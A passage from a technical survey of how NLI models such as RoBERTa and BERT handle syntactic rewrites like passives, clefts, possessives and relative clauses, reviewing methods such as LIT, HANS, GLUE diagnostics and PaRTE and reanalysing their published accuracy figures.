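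The 2011 table's rule for particle shift has slots for a verb and a noun phrase around the fixed word "up". As printed, it does not exclude pronouns or prepositions. A program that applies it to SNLI would need to check that the object is not a pronoun, and would also need either a parser to label the particles or a list of verbs and particles known to allow the shift. Captions contain plenty of suitable cases, such as "puts on a helmet" and "takes off his shoes".

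### Relative clauses and adjectives

A writer can shorten "a man who is wearing a hat" to "a man wearing a hat" by dropping the relative pronoun and the form of "be". This also works before a prepositional phrase, so "the dog that is on the couch" can become "the dog on the couch". Dropping the pronoun alone works only if it is not the subject of its clause. "The dog that the man is walking" can become "the dog the man is walking", but "The dog that barked ran away" cannot become "The dog barked ran away."

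The 2011 table has two rows labelled "reduced relative clause", and neither contains a relative clause. One would shorten a phrase such as "although they believe that" by dropping "that". The other would turn "very happy that they won" into "happy they won", which weakens the meaning by also dropping "very". A real relative-clause rule appears in a worked example elsewhere in the paper, where Ganitkevitch and colleagues derive "cartoons insulting the prophet" from "cartoons that are offensive to the prophet". One rule drops "that", another drops "are" and "to", and a third replaces "offensive". Applied alone, the rule that drops "that" would turn the noun phrase "the dog that barked" into the sentence "The dog barked."

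Expanding a short clause is harder than reducing a full one, because the writer has to supply a tense and a verb form. "A box containing toys" becomes "a box that contains toys", not "a box that is containing toys". The expansion may also remove an ambiguity. In "A man is filming a woman holding a phone", the man might be the one holding the phone. "A woman who is holding a phone" rules out that reading, so the rewritten premise clearly entails that the woman has a phone, while the original may not.

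Commas can change the meaning as well. "The dogs that are wet are sleeping" contains a restrictive clause, which picks out some of the dogs. "The dogs, which are wet, are sleeping" contains a non-restrictive clause, which adds a fact about all of them. The hypothesis "All of the dogs are wet" follows from the second sentence but is neutral given the first. The difference matters less after "a" or "an". In one pair from SICK, an NLI dataset introduced in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (Marelli, Menini and colleagues, 2014), "a black, red, white and pink dress" becomes "a dress, which is black, red, white and pink", but the woman in the sentence is still wearing the same dress.

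This SICK pair also illustrates the change from an adjective to a relative clause. The standard easy case is "red rose" to "a rose which is red", which *NeuralLog* (Chen, Gao and Moss, 2021) uses to illustrate syntactic variation. The rewrite keeps the meaning because a red rose is both a rose and red. Linguists call such adjectives intersective.

Other adjectives do not describe the object on their own. A former president is no longer a president, and "a president who is former" is not good English. "The main entrance" and "an alleged thief" cannot be rewritten this way either. A rewrite is more dangerous when it sounds fine but changes the meaning. "Two old friends are hugging" suggests a long friendship, while "Two friends who are old are hugging" gives their age, which contradicts a hypothesis about two teenagers. A test can avoid most of these problems by allowing only adjectives for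 colour, material, shape and visible condition, which captions use often.

### Passives, clefts and datives

Kostić and colleagues automatically convert a sentence to the passive only if it has a subject and a direct object, the subject is not "it", and the main verb is not "have". The last condition rules out "A helmet is had by the man." They convert a passive sentence to the active only if it includes a by-phrase, since otherwise the active version would have no subject.

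These conditions concern grammar, and a sentence can meet all of them and still change its meaning:

- **Quantifiers.** "Every child is holding a balloon" suggests one balloon per child. "A balloon is being held by every child" may suggest a single balloon that they all hold, so a reader who accepted "There are several balloons" for the first premise might reject it for the second.
- **Pronouns.** In "A boy is hugging his dog", the dog is most likely the boy's. In "His dog is being hugged by a boy", it may well be someone else's.
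- **A missing by-phrase.** "A ball is being chased" is weaker than "A dog is chasing a ball". If it replaces the original premise, the hypothesis "An animal is chasing something" changes from entailment to neutral.

Clefts keep the content words but add a presupposition. "It is a dog that is chasing the ball" presupposes that something is chasing the ball, and usually implies that only the dog is. The premise "A dog and a cat are chasing the ball" entails "A cat is chasing the ball", but many people would reject "It is a cat that is chasing the ball" because it implies that the dog isn't.

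A cleft's presupposition matters more when the sentence is negated. If nothing is chasing the ball, "A dog is not chasing the ball" is true, but "It is not a dog that is chasing the ball" suggests that something else is. Clefts are therefore safest in affirmative sentences where only one person or thing could fill the role. Even then, annotators might disagree about them more than about the other rewrites on this list.

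Whether a sentence allows the dative alternation depends mostly on the verb. "Gives a bone to the dog" and "gives the dog a bone" are both natural, but "explains the rules to the children" does not become "explains the children the rules". Ganitkevitch and colleagues discuss "provide decontamination equipment to Japan", which is fine, and "provide Japan decontamination equipment", which is doubtful. Their program learned a rule that reorders the phrases and replaces "provide" with "give". The result is grammatical, but it is no longer a syntactic paraphrase because a content word has changed.

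The phrase after "to" also has to name a recipient. "Throws a ball to the dog" can become "throws the dog a ball", but "throws a ball to the ground" can't be reworded this way. Pronouns are a further restriction, because most speakers would say "gives it to the dog", not "gives the dog it". Kostić and colleagues require a direct object and a phrase that the parser labels as a dative, but they have no list of suitable verbs. They rely on the parser and the language model that writes the new sentence to avoid bad results.

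### One pair with three rewrites

Possessives, particle shifts and relative clauses can all occur in one short caption. In this invented SNLI-style entailment pair, the premise is "A man wearing a red hat is holding up the girl's kite" and the hypothesis is "A person wearing a hat is holding up the girl's toy." Each row of the table changes one construction.

| Construction | Rewritten premise | Rewritten hypothesis | Expected label (premise, hypothesis or both rewritten) |
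|---|---|---|---|
| Possessive | A man wearing a red hat is holding up the kite of the girl. | A person wearing a hat is holding up the toy of the girl. | entailment |
| Particle shift | A man wearing a red hat is holding the girl's kite up. | A person wearing a hat is holding the girl's toy up. | entailment |
| Relative clause | A man who is wearing a red hat is holding up the girl's kite. | A person who is wearing a hat is holding up the girl's toy. | entailment |

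Each row provides three test pairs: the rewritten premise with the original hypothesis, the original premise with the rewritten hypothesis, and both rewritten sentences together. Comparing a model's results on these pairs can help explain its errors. If it fails when only one sentence is rewritten but succeeds when both are, it probably relies on the two sentences having the same form. If it fails whenever the premise is rewritten, and only then, the construction itself may be causing difficulty in the premise.

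A model that always answers "entailment" would get all nine test pairs right, so the test also needs pairs with other labels. Changing "toy" to "favourite toy" in the hypothesis makes the label neutral, and changing "holding up" to "putting down" makes it a contradiction. Applying the same three rewrites to both new pairs brings the total to 27 test pairs, nine for each label.

The rewrites can also be combined. Three constructions give eight versions of each sentence, counting the original, and so 64 versions of each pair. Some combinations are awkward even though each change works separately. For example, applying the possessive and particle rules together gives "holding the kite of the girl up". Changing one construction at a time avoids such sentences and shows which change caused an error.

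### Which constructions the earlier lists include

Liu and colleagues thought their network had learned two patterns, which they called "possessive rule" and "verb particle shift". Both names appear in the 2011 table. Another of their examples groups "wearing a pink dress" with "in a pink dress" and "dressed in pink". These are reasonable paraphrases, but the second phrase drops the verb and the third changes the noun "dress" to "dressed", so neither is a syntactic paraphrase of the first.

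The table shows how three sources cover the seven constructions. GLUE is a 2018 benchmark that combines several language-understanding tasks. Its diagnostic set is a small collection of NLI pairs labelled by linguistic phenomenon.

| Construction | Ganitkevitch and colleagues | Bhagat and Hovy | GLUE diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessive | yes | part of synonym substitution | genitives and partitives |
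| Particle shift | yes | no | no |
| Relative clause | one rule, in a worked example | no | relative clauses, restrictivity |
| Adjective to relative clause | no | no | intersectivity (related) |
| Passive | yes, in limited cases | change of voice | active/passive |
| It-cleft | no | no | no |
| Dative alternation | yes | no | datives |

The 2011 rules for the passive are limited because the grammar cannot represent changes in verb form. It cannot relate "leaks" to "is leaking" by a general rule, so it mainly handles cases where the verb form stays the same. One example used to explain this limit pairs "the reactor leaks radiation" with "radiation is leaking from the reactor", but both sentences are active.

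Bhagat and Hovy classify paraphrases by the words that change, which explains why several purely structural changes have no class of their own. They also counted how often each operation occurs in 355 phrase pairs sampled from two collections of paraphrases. Changes of voice made up about 1% of the operations in each sample, while synonym substitution made up 37% in one and 19% in the other. The samples were small, but they suggest that a researcher who collects natural paraphrases will find few changes of voice, and that producing syntactic rewrites deliberately is more practical.

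### Accuracy by construction

No study appears to report NLI accuracy separately for possessives or particle shifts, the two constructions that Liu and colleagues named. The available figures for these either combine several phenomena or measure something else. Separate results exist for passives and clefts, and HANS provides some for relative clauses.

The GLUE diagnostic set comes closest to covering possessives. It contains 550 pairs, made by slightly editing sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers, so the two sentences in a pair share most of their words and structure. Each pair is labelled in both directions, with each sentence serving once as the premise, and tagged from a list of 33 phenomena. Classifiers trained only on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the set, close to chance, so the cues that work on those datasets are of little use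 here.

The original GLUE results are correlations between predicted and correct labels, where 100 is perfect and zero is no better than chance. Six language researchers averaged 80 on a sample of 50 pairs. The best of 17 models, mostly based on LSTMs, scored 28 overall and 35 on the group of 12 phenomena that includes genitives, datives, passives and relative clauses. These models are far behind current ones. GLUE reports separate scores for only six phenomena, of which only restrictivity is closely related to the constructions discussed here. Just one model scored above zero on restrictivity. That result is rough because there are so few pairs for each phenomenon, but it is consistent with the concern that "the dogs that are wet" and "the dogs, which are wet" are easy to confuse.

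A separate score for genitives would still not measure performance on paraphrases, because the set mixes possessives with partitives such as "one of the dogs", and many of its pairs test whether a model notices a difference in meaning. For instance, an item tagged active/passive pairs a sentence about what Cape sparrows eat with "Cape sparrows are eaten." The set labels pairs in both directions, so a researcher could find the paraphrases by selecting the genitive pairs labelled as entailment both ways, and score only those.

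SICK offers a similar opportunity on a larger scale, with 5,595 neutral pairs, 2,821 entailed pairs and 1,424 contradictions. Its sentences were produced by applying expansion rules. The release page, *The SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) dataset for relatedness and entailment*, includes a version that records which rule was used in each case, so anyone could calculate a current model's accuracy by rule. Some pairs change adjectives to relative clauses or back, such as "rock which is vertical and white" and "a white, vertical rock". Others are looser, such as "fishing poles" and "tools used for fishing", and would need separate treatment because they replace or add content words.

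The NeuralLog system of Chen and colleagues shows how much such variation can matter on SICK. It searches for a series of steps from the premise to the hypothesis. Some steps use logical rules to make a sentence more general or more specific, and others replace a phrase with one that a neural network identifies as a paraphrase. The complete system scored 90.3% on SICK's 4,927 test pairs, and 71.4% without the paraphrase component. Syntax alone does not explain this 18.9-point difference, because the component also accepts changes of wording, such as between "down the road" and "along a roadway".

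Chen and colleagues examined individual errors and traced many of those on entailed pairs to the parser. In the pair about the black, red, white and pink dress, for example, the long list of colours led the parser to split a single sentence into two trees. When a system depends on a parser, an error on a relative clause may therefore come from the parse rather than the inference that follows it. Kostić and colleagues avoided part of this problem by leaving embedded clauses unchanged, but they combined the results for all their syntactic changes into one score and did not test possessives or particle shifts.

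## Producing rewrites with a grammar

To apply a rule such as "X verbs Y ↔ Y is verbed by X" to thousands of captions, a program has to find X and Y, put the verb in the right form, and detect ungrammatical results. In *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2020) did this with a large grammar that linguists had built by hand. They turned SNLI and MultiNLI sentences into passives and it-clefts, then checked whether BERT and RoBERTa still labelled the pairs correctly.

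### From a sentence to its rewrite

The English Resource Grammar is about 30 years old and still growing. *Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger, 2024) reports 300 syntactic constructions and a lexicon of 45,000 entries. It is a precision grammar, meaning that the grammar should assign a structure to ordinary English sentences and none to impossible ones. A program can use it to convert a sentence into a representation of its meaning, or such a representation back into sentences.

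Li and colleagues' program, LIT, rewrites a sentence in four steps:

1. It parses the sentence and obtains its meaning representation.
2. It edits the representation with a rule for one construction.
3. It generates the sentences that the grammar allows for the edited representation.
4. It keeps the sentence with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a sentence of N words or word pieces w₁ … w_N, it is

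perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

The last step therefore favours the wording that is most typical of GPT-2's training text.

The rule for it-clefts shows what an edit looks like. The table gives a simplified representation of "Alice saw Bob". Here x3 and x9 stand for the two people, e2 stands for the event of seeing, and h1 and h14 are labels that let one part of the representation refer to another.

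| Part of the representation | "Alice saw Bob" | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| People | named(x3, "Alice"), named(x9, "Bob") | the same |
| Seeing | h1: see(e2, x3, x9), with e2 in the past | the same |
| Cleft | none | h14: it-cleft(e15, x3, h1), with e15 in the present |
| Top of the sentence | h1 | h14 |
| Main event | e2 | e15 |

The rule adds a cleft predicate with two arguments, Alice (x3) and the statement that Alice saw Bob (h1). It then makes this predicate the top of the sentence and makes the cleft's event, e15, the main event. The verb "see" stays in the past tense, so the output is "It is Alice who saw Bob." Using x9 instead of x3 as the cleft predicate's first argument would put the focus on Bob.

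If a rule produces a representation that no grammatical sentence expresses, the generator returns nothing. LIT therefore avoids strings like "Alice may will see Bob" without the researcher having to list every exception in advance.

LIT has rules for passives, it-clefts, yes/no questions, negation, tense and aspect, the modal "may", and swapping subject and object, but none for possessives, particle shifts or relative clauses. Particle shift might not need a rule, because the grammar often allows several sentences for one representation, and these are likely to include both "holds up a cup" and "holds a cup up". A researcher could parse the caption, regenerate it and keep both versions.

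### RoBERTa's accuracy on the rewrites

Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, the strongest of their four models, on MultiNLI and tested it on pairs from the development set. They rewrote both sentences as passives or clefts and kept the original label. They also made three edits that should change the label. Adding "may" to the premise turns an entailment or contradiction into a neutral pair, because "Alice may be driving a car" does not mean that she is. Putting one sentence in the future and the other in the past should also make such a pair neutral, since the sentences then describe different times.

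The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy in percent. The last column is for a second copy, which Li and colleagues trained on the original data plus automatically edited pairs of all five kinds.

| Edit | Label after the edit | Before the edit | After the edit | After the edit, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive in both sentences | unchanged | 95.28 | 90.99 | 91.85 |
| It-cleft in both sentences | unchanged | 91.86 | 85.17 | 89.80 |
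| "May" in the premise | neutral | 90.90 | 15.13 | 99.11 |
| Future and past tense | neutral | 93.21 | 5.43 | 99.10 |
| Future and past tense, other way round | neutral | 91.60 | 41.98 | 99.62 |

The model lost 4.3 points on passives and 6.7 on clefts, but 50 to 88 on edits that change the label. It seems to have kept answering "entailment" or "contradiction" when a small grammatical word or a verb ending had made that answer wrong. Li and colleagues connect this to the lexical-overlap shortcut found with HANS.

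The 90.99% on passives is therefore ambiguous, like earlier models' correct answers on the HANS passives. A model could reach this figure because it handles the passive well or because it doesn't detect it.

The labels for the tense and modality edits are doubtful, because Li and colleagues assigned them by a strict logical rule. They note that "Alice died" contradicts "Alice will be eating", although the rule labels the pair neutral. Their three expert annotators agreed with the assigned label for only 76% of the label-changing pairs they checked. That error rate is high, but it cannot explain an accuracy of 5%.

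### How much weight the small drops can bear

Li and colleagues list 236 passive pairs, but their percentages fit a total of 233. If the total is 233, RoBERTa-large labelled 222 pairs correctly before the rewrite and 212 after it. With so few pairs, the true drop could plausibly be from about one to seven percentage points.

The drop in accuracy on passives is probably not zero. On about 350 passive pairs from MultiNLI's other genres, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 94.84% to 89.40%. The other three models lost between 3.9 and 6.4 points on the first set of pairs. The cleft result is firmer because it covers 971 pairs, and RoBERTa-large got 65 fewer of them right. But on SNLI the same model lost only 2.8 points on passives and 1.9 on clefts, so the size of the effect depends on the dataset.

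Li and colleagues also report a consistency of 93.99% for passives and 91.04% for clefts. They define consistency as the share of pairs that receive the same predicted label before and after the edit, but their figures for label-changing edits don't fit this definition. On one set of 37 SNLI pairs, RoBERTa-large's accuracy was 94.59% before the edit and zero after it, and its consistency was 5.41%. If the model had mostly kept its old answers, consistency by this definition would have been high. But 5.41% is two pairs out of 37, the two that the model got wrong both times.

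The measure therefore seems to count pairs that a model gets right both times or wrong both times. This differs from counting pairs whose label stays the same only when one wrong label replaces another, so it makes little difference for passives and clefts. On this reading, 12 of the 233 passive pairs went from right to wrong and two went from wrong to right.

The labels are a more serious problem than the sample size. The expert annotators checked 100 transformed pairs and agreed with the assigned label for 79% overall, 92% of the label-preserving pairs and 76% of the rest. These figures imply that only about 20 of the 100 pairs were label-preserving, so the 92% is a rough estimate. If it holds for the 233 passive pairs, the annotators would reject about 19 of their labels, nearly twice the number of pairs the model lost. Some of those labels were probably doubtful before the rewrite, and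 these would lower the model's scores on both the original and the rewritten pairs. Still, bad labels could account for the entire drop on passives.

For clefts the likeliest source of bad labels is the implication that nobody else is involved.

### Grammatical but unnatural

A precision grammar can reject ungrammatical sentences, but not grammatical ones that sound odd. Li and colleagues note that this limits quality especially for passives. Their examples include "Soccer is being played by adults", which is merely stiff, and "A bike is being ridden by no woman", which few people would write. GPT-2 can only choose among the sentences the grammar generates, so if all of them are odd, an odd one goes into the test.

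Three graduate students judged 50 sentences for each of eleven edits. A majority accepted at least 90% of the sentences for ten of the edits, but only 82% of past-tense passives. The published results cover passives and clefts only in combination with another edit, usually a change of tense, so there is no separate grammaticality figure for the rewrites behind the 4.3-point and 6.7-point drops.

Clefts raise a similar concern, because speakers use them only when the context calls for it. Li and colleagues found that about 0.2% of the MultiNLI sentences LIT can process are it-clefts, while about 7% are passives. A model's error on a cleft may therefore reflect how rare the construction is. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) prompts ChatGPT for paraphrases with a different structure, and instructs it to use clefts sparingly and only where they sound natural.

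LIT also doesn't always change one construction at a time. When the cleft focuses on the object, all of Li and colleagues' examples change the voice as well. "A woman is performing music" becomes "It is music that is being performed by a woman" rather than "It is music that a woman is performing." An error on such a sentence could come from the cleft, the passive or the combination.

The experiment is also limited because Li and colleagues always rewrote both sentences of a pair. Their results therefore cannot show whether a model relies on the two sentences having the same form.

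### Which sentences LIT can rewrite

LIT produced at least one rewrite of both sentences for 21.0% of MultiNLI pairs and 19.7% of SNLI pairs. Passives were much rarer, with 236 pairs from MultiNLI's development set (about 2%) and 586 from SNLI's (about 6%).

These pairs are also easier than average. RoBERTa-large scored 95.28% on the passive pairs before the rewrite, compared with 90.01% on the whole development set. Rewriting a pair in the passive requires a clear subject, verb and object in both sentences, and such sentences tend to be simple. The results may not carry over to the other 98% of the data.

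Li and colleagues expected a better grammar to help. The version they describe covered 82.6% of the sentences in a large sample of the *Wall Street Journal*. By 2024, Flickinger had reported 95.9% for one section of the same newspaper text. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) gives 94% for reasonably well-edited English. These figures count all sentences that receive an analysis, even if the analysis is wrong.

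Better parsing would probably not raise the 20% by much. Captions are short, and parsing fails mostly on long sentences. In Flickinger's test the grammar covered at least 97% of sentences between 6 and 20 words long, but only 76% of those between 41 and 45. A more likely obstacle is that many captions contain nothing for a rule to change. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" has no main verb, so it has no passive and no tense. The rewrite must also succeed for both sentences in a pair. If the two outcomes were independent, a success rate of 45% for single sentences would give only 20% for pairs.

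The method is also limited to English, and Li and colleagues say more than twenty years of work went into the grammar. *The DELPH-IN Grammary*, by Bond and Flickinger, collects 23 grammars of the same type for 17 languages, but only those for English, German, Japanese, Norwegian and Spanish are mature and have broad coverage. Each new language would also need its own transformation rules.

### What training on the rewrites changed

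To train the second model in the results table, Li and colleagues added about 13,000 cleft pairs, 3,000 passive pairs, 13,000 pairs with "may" and 6,000 with mismatched tenses to MultiNLI's 392,000 training pairs. Accuracy on the normal development set rose only slightly, from 90.01% to 90.14%.

The extra training gained two pairs on passives, from 212 to 214. It gained about 45 on clefts, which closed most of the gap. This suggests that the first model had trouble with clefts partly because it was trained on so few. But the same rule produced both the training and test labels. If the rule mislabels certain clefts, a model can learn to repeat the mistake and score higher for it, so the gain does not show that the labels were right.

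The jump to 99% on tense and modality has a simpler possible explanation, which Li and colleagues acknowledge. Every edited pair with "may" or mismatched tenses had the label "neutral", so a model could succeed by learning to associate these forms with that label.

Li and colleagues also tested combinations that the model had not seen in training. When one sentence was in the future tense, the other was in the past, and both were passive, accuracy rose from 6.78% to 94.92%. With clefts instead of passives, it rose from 6.18% to 76.06%. They take this as a sign that the model learned something systematic. However, a model that had learned only to answer "neutral" when the tenses differ would also do well. Clefts might weaken that cue, because they add a present-tense "is" to both sentences. A better test would put both sentences in the future tense, where the original label should usually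 still be correct and the shortcut should not apply.

### Hand-written rules without a grammar

A program can also make passives from an ordinary parser's output. Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, used one tool to find who does what to whom in an SNLI hypothesis and another to choose the verb form, then swapped the noun phrases on either side of the verb. Their rules produced passives for 2,325 of SNLI's 9,824 test pairs, or 24%. The yield was this high partly because they left the premise unchanged, so only the hypothesis had to be suitable.

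Three models trained on ordinary SNLI did somewhat worse on the passives than on the full test set. A fine-tuned transformer went from 89.8% to 84.3%, ESIM from 87.9% to 80.8%, and Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, from 84.6% to 83.0%. Kim and colleagues compared the passives with the full test set rather than with the seed pairs they were made from. If those seed pairs were easier than average, as Li and colleagues' were, the true drops are larger.

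For entailed pairs, they also made a version with the roles reversed, changing "A woman is using a large umbrella" to "A woman is being used by a large umbrella." No model got more than 5.4% of these right. After training on both kinds of rewrite, the transformer scored 89.2% on passives and 99.2% on reversals. Decomposable Attention scored only 50.4% on reversals and fell to 73.3% on passives, because it cannot distinguish the two.

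The 99.2% result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a hypothesis-only model with the same extra training got 96% of the reversals right. A person being used by an umbrella is absurd whatever the premise, so a model can reject that hypothesis without reading the premise. LIT's rule for swapping subject and object has the same weakness, since it produces sentences such as "The mountain looks at the people."

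Kim and colleagues' rules rewrite more hypotheses than LIT does, but no grammar checks the output, so a parsing error can put a faulty rewrite in the test. Kim and colleagues describe the programs as rather complicated even for the passive, and they expected rarer constructions to be hard to automate.

### Templates

A template avoids parsing. For the possessive, a researcher could write "The [person]'s [relative] is [verb]ing" and "The [relative] of the [person] is [verb]ing", and fill the slots from lists of people ("doctor"), family relations ("sister") and verbs ("sleep"). Because the possessed noun is always a family relation, unsafe cases such as "the girl's drawing" never arise. The correct label follows from the pattern, and only the intended construction changes.

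Templates can also prevent absurd sentences, because the researcher chooses the vocabulary, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS. Such sentences are much harder to avoid when the researcher starts from a real caption.

Sentences from a single template vary in their words but share one structure, so a model may succeed or fail on them because of something peculiar to that structure. They are also unlike the captions a classifier normally sees. LIT and the rules of Kim and colleagues start from real pairs, so they can show whether a model that labelled a particular caption correctly still does so after the rewrite.

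### A network that follows a target parse

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, replaced rules with a neural network trained on more than 50 million pairs of English sentences. In each pair, one sentence was a machine translation of the other's Czech counterpart. They parsed both sentences and trained the network to produce the second sentence from the first sentence and the second's parse.

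Supplying a full parse for every rewrite would be tedious, so a user gives only the top two levels of the tree, which for a simple sentence are "sentence → noun phrase + verb phrase". Another network expands this outline into a full parse. Iyyer and colleagues used the twenty most frequent outlines in their data and discarded rewrites that differed too much from the original sentence.

The network can be run on almost any sentence, but it is less reliable than a grammar. Crowd workers judged 62% of a sample to be grammatical paraphrases, 19% to be ungrammatical paraphrases and 18% not to be paraphrases. Ordinary back-translation, with no control over syntax, did about equally well. When the network was given an outline to follow, 52% of its outputs matched it.

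Some rewrites are good. For example, a sentence that began with "there is no pleasure" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Others are poor because the outline does not suit the sentence. One outline turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "look at the time the thief comes."

Iyyer and colleagues tested the rewrites on SICK with an LSTM-based classifier. They rewrote the first sentence of each pair using ten outlines and counted a pair as broken if the classifier got the original right and at least one rewrite wrong. This happened for 33.8% of the pairs, compared with 20.4% for back-translation. After they trained the classifier on similar rewrites, the figure fell to 19.8%, while accuracy on the normal test set rose from 82.1% to 82.7%.

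The 33.8% is not comparable with LIT's results, because a model with ten chances to fail will fail more often than a model with one. Crowd workers also agreed with the original label for only 77.7% of the rewrites that the classifier had labelled differently, so a fair number of the apparent failures may be correct answers for rewrites that changed the meaning.

The outlines are also too coarse for the constructions on this field's usual lists. "A dog is chasing the ball", "The ball is being chased by a dog" and "It is a dog that is chasing the ball" all have the same outline, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Possessives, particle shifts, relative clauses and datives change the structure further down the tree, where an outline has no effect. The method is better suited to larger changes, such as moving a phrase or clause to the front.

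Full parses would give finer control, but language models have had difficulty following them. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, gave GPT-4 a parse with the words removed and asked for a sentence that fitted it. The sentence matched the parse exactly in 18% of cases, or 20% with five examples in the prompt. When it didn't match, GPT-4 had often added an adjective or adverb. Newer models may do better.

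Xefteri and colleagues got much closer with a method that writes several sentences in parallel, scores each partial sentence against the target parse and drops those that match it poorly. With the small model GPT-2-large, the F1 score for overlap between the requested and actual parses rose from 12% to about 93%. Their method accepts any sentence with the right structure, so producing paraphrases would also require a constraint on meaning.

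Prompting works better when the goal is a particular label and the structure does not matter. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes 3,000 SNLI pairs edited by Google's Gemini, 500 for each of the six possible label changes. One pair in ten was checked by hand. Gemini can edit captions that have no transitive verb, but an NLI model's error on an edited pair cannot be traced to a particular construction.

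## Producing free paraphrases and checking that the label still holds

A rule for producing passives or clefts applies only to sentences with the right structure. A language model can paraphrase almost any sentence, but it tends to change the words along with the construction, and it may change the meaning too. Most of the work in a test built on free paraphrases is therefore checking them. Verma and colleagues had people check the paraphrases, while Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, used the same classifiers that they were testing.

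### From 14,400 sentences to 1,126 pairs

Verma and colleagues built their test set, PaRTE, from the 2,400 test pairs of the first three RTE challenges. They used a paraphrasing model based on T5 to generate three paraphrases of each premise and each hypothesis. The table shows how few of these passed the checks.

| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Generate three rewrites of each sentence | 14,400 sentences |
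| Drop rewrites that share too many words with the original | 956 premises and 1,493 hypotheses |
| Have crowd workers judge grammar and meaning | 550 premises and 800 hypotheses |
| Keep the best rewrite of each sentence and form pairs | 1,178 pairs from 914 seed pairs |
| Check by hand that the old label still fits | 1,126 pairs |

The overlap filter removed 83% of the sentences. It uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words that two sentences share by the number of different words in both together:

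J(S, S′) = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

The paper's main text describes dropping rewrites with a high index, using a threshold of 0.75, but the appendix describes dropping those with an overlap of at most 25%, which is nearly the opposite. The main text is almost certainly right, because paraphrasing models tend to stay close to the original, so 83% of the rewrites are unlikely to have shared so few words with it.

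This filter matters a great deal for research on syntax, because a syntactic paraphrase keeps the content words by definition. The table gives the index for three rewrites from earlier in this field's standard list, with "'s" counted as a word and capitals ignored.

| Original | Rewrite | Jaccard index | Below 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man holds up a cup | A man holds a cup up | 5/5 = 1.00 | no |
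| The woman's dog is sleeping on the rug | The dog of the woman is sleeping on the rug | 7/9 = 0.78 | no |
| A dog is chasing the ball | The ball is being chased by a dog | 5/9 = 0.56 | yes |

Every particle shift scores 1.00, so the filter removes them all. A change of possessive passes the filter only if the two sentences share six words or fewer. The passive in the last row passes because the sentence is short and "chasing" and "chased" count as different words. The same change would fail if the sentences shared more than twelve words, which is normal for a premise taken from the news. PaRTE therefore contains few purely syntactic paraphrases, most of them probably passives of short hypotheses, and its results are about rewording in general.

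The crowd workers saw an original sentence beside its rewrites, scored each rewrite from 0 to 100 for how well it kept the meaning, and marked whether it was grammatical. Verma and colleagues kept rewrites that scored above 75, which allows small differences in meaning. In their example, a premise about the security costs of a G8 summit changes from "is expected to top $150 million" to "will top $150 million". The rewrite makes a stronger claim, but the label still holds because the hypothesis, that more than $150 million will probably be spent, follows from both versions.

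A worker who sees only the two versions of a sentence cannot judge whether a small difference matters, because that depends on the other sentence in the pair. Verma and colleagues therefore checked the pairs themselves and removed the 52 whose label might no longer fit. The problem was more common where more had changed. They removed 13 of the 415 pairs with a rewritten premise (3%), 29 of the 631 with a rewritten hypothesis (5%) and 10 of the 132 with both rewritten (8%).

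Removing the 52 doubtful pairs matters because models also change their answers on few pairs. RoBERTa, the most stable model in the study, changed its answer on 90 of the final 1,126. If the 52 pairs had stayed in the test and RoBERTa had correctly changed its answer on all of them, its flip rate would have risen from 8.0% to 12.1%, and more than a third of its apparent failures would have been correct answers.

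### Why accuracy barely moves when answers flip

Verma and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailed", and asked GPT-3 for a yes or no without any training examples. They published each model's accuracy on the original pairs, its accuracy on the rewritten pairs, and its flip rate, the share of pairs on which its answer changed. With only two labels, every flip turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so readers can calculate how many of each a model made from these three figures.

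For RoBERTa, the calculation goes as follows. Its accuracy fell from 83.83% to 82.59%, or from 944 correct answers to 930, a net loss of 14. Its flip rate was 7.99%, which is 90 pairs. If b is the number of correct answers lost and c the number gained, then

b + c = 90 and b − c = 14, so b = 52 and c = 38.

Two other published figures confirm the result. RoBERTa changed its answer on 5.5% of the pairs it had originally got right, which matches 52 of 944, and on 20.88% of those it had got wrong, which matches 38 of 182. The number of pairs removed by hand is also 52, but this is a coincidence.

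The same calculation works for the other models.

| Model | Accuracy, original pairs (%) | Accuracy, rewritten pairs (%) | Flip rate (%) | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 53.99 | 54.70 | 15.27 | 82 | 90 |
| LSTM | 51.59 | 51.24 | 16.69 | 96 | 92 |
| BERT | 72.11 | 72.55 | 9.50 | 51 | 56 |
| RoBERTa | 83.83 | 82.59 | 7.99 | 52 | 38 |
| GPT-3 | 80.90 | 79.12 | 10.12 | 67 | 47 |

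In the clearest case, BERT changed its answer on 107 pairs after rewording, yet its accuracy rose by 0.4 points because it gained slightly more correct answers than it lost. A researcher who compared only the two accuracy figures would conclude that rewording had no effect on BERT.

McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether accuracy has really changed when a model answers the same items twice. It ignores the pairs on which correctness stayed the same and asks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. For RoBERTa,

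χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (52 − 38)² / 90 = 2.18,

which gives a p-value of about 0.14. If a flip were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in seven tries. So there is no good evidence that RoBERTa is less accurate on the rewritten pairs. For GPT-3, which lost 67 answers and gained 47, the p-value is about 0.06, which is suggestive at most. Both p-values are somewhat too small, because some seed pairs appear in PaRTE more than once.

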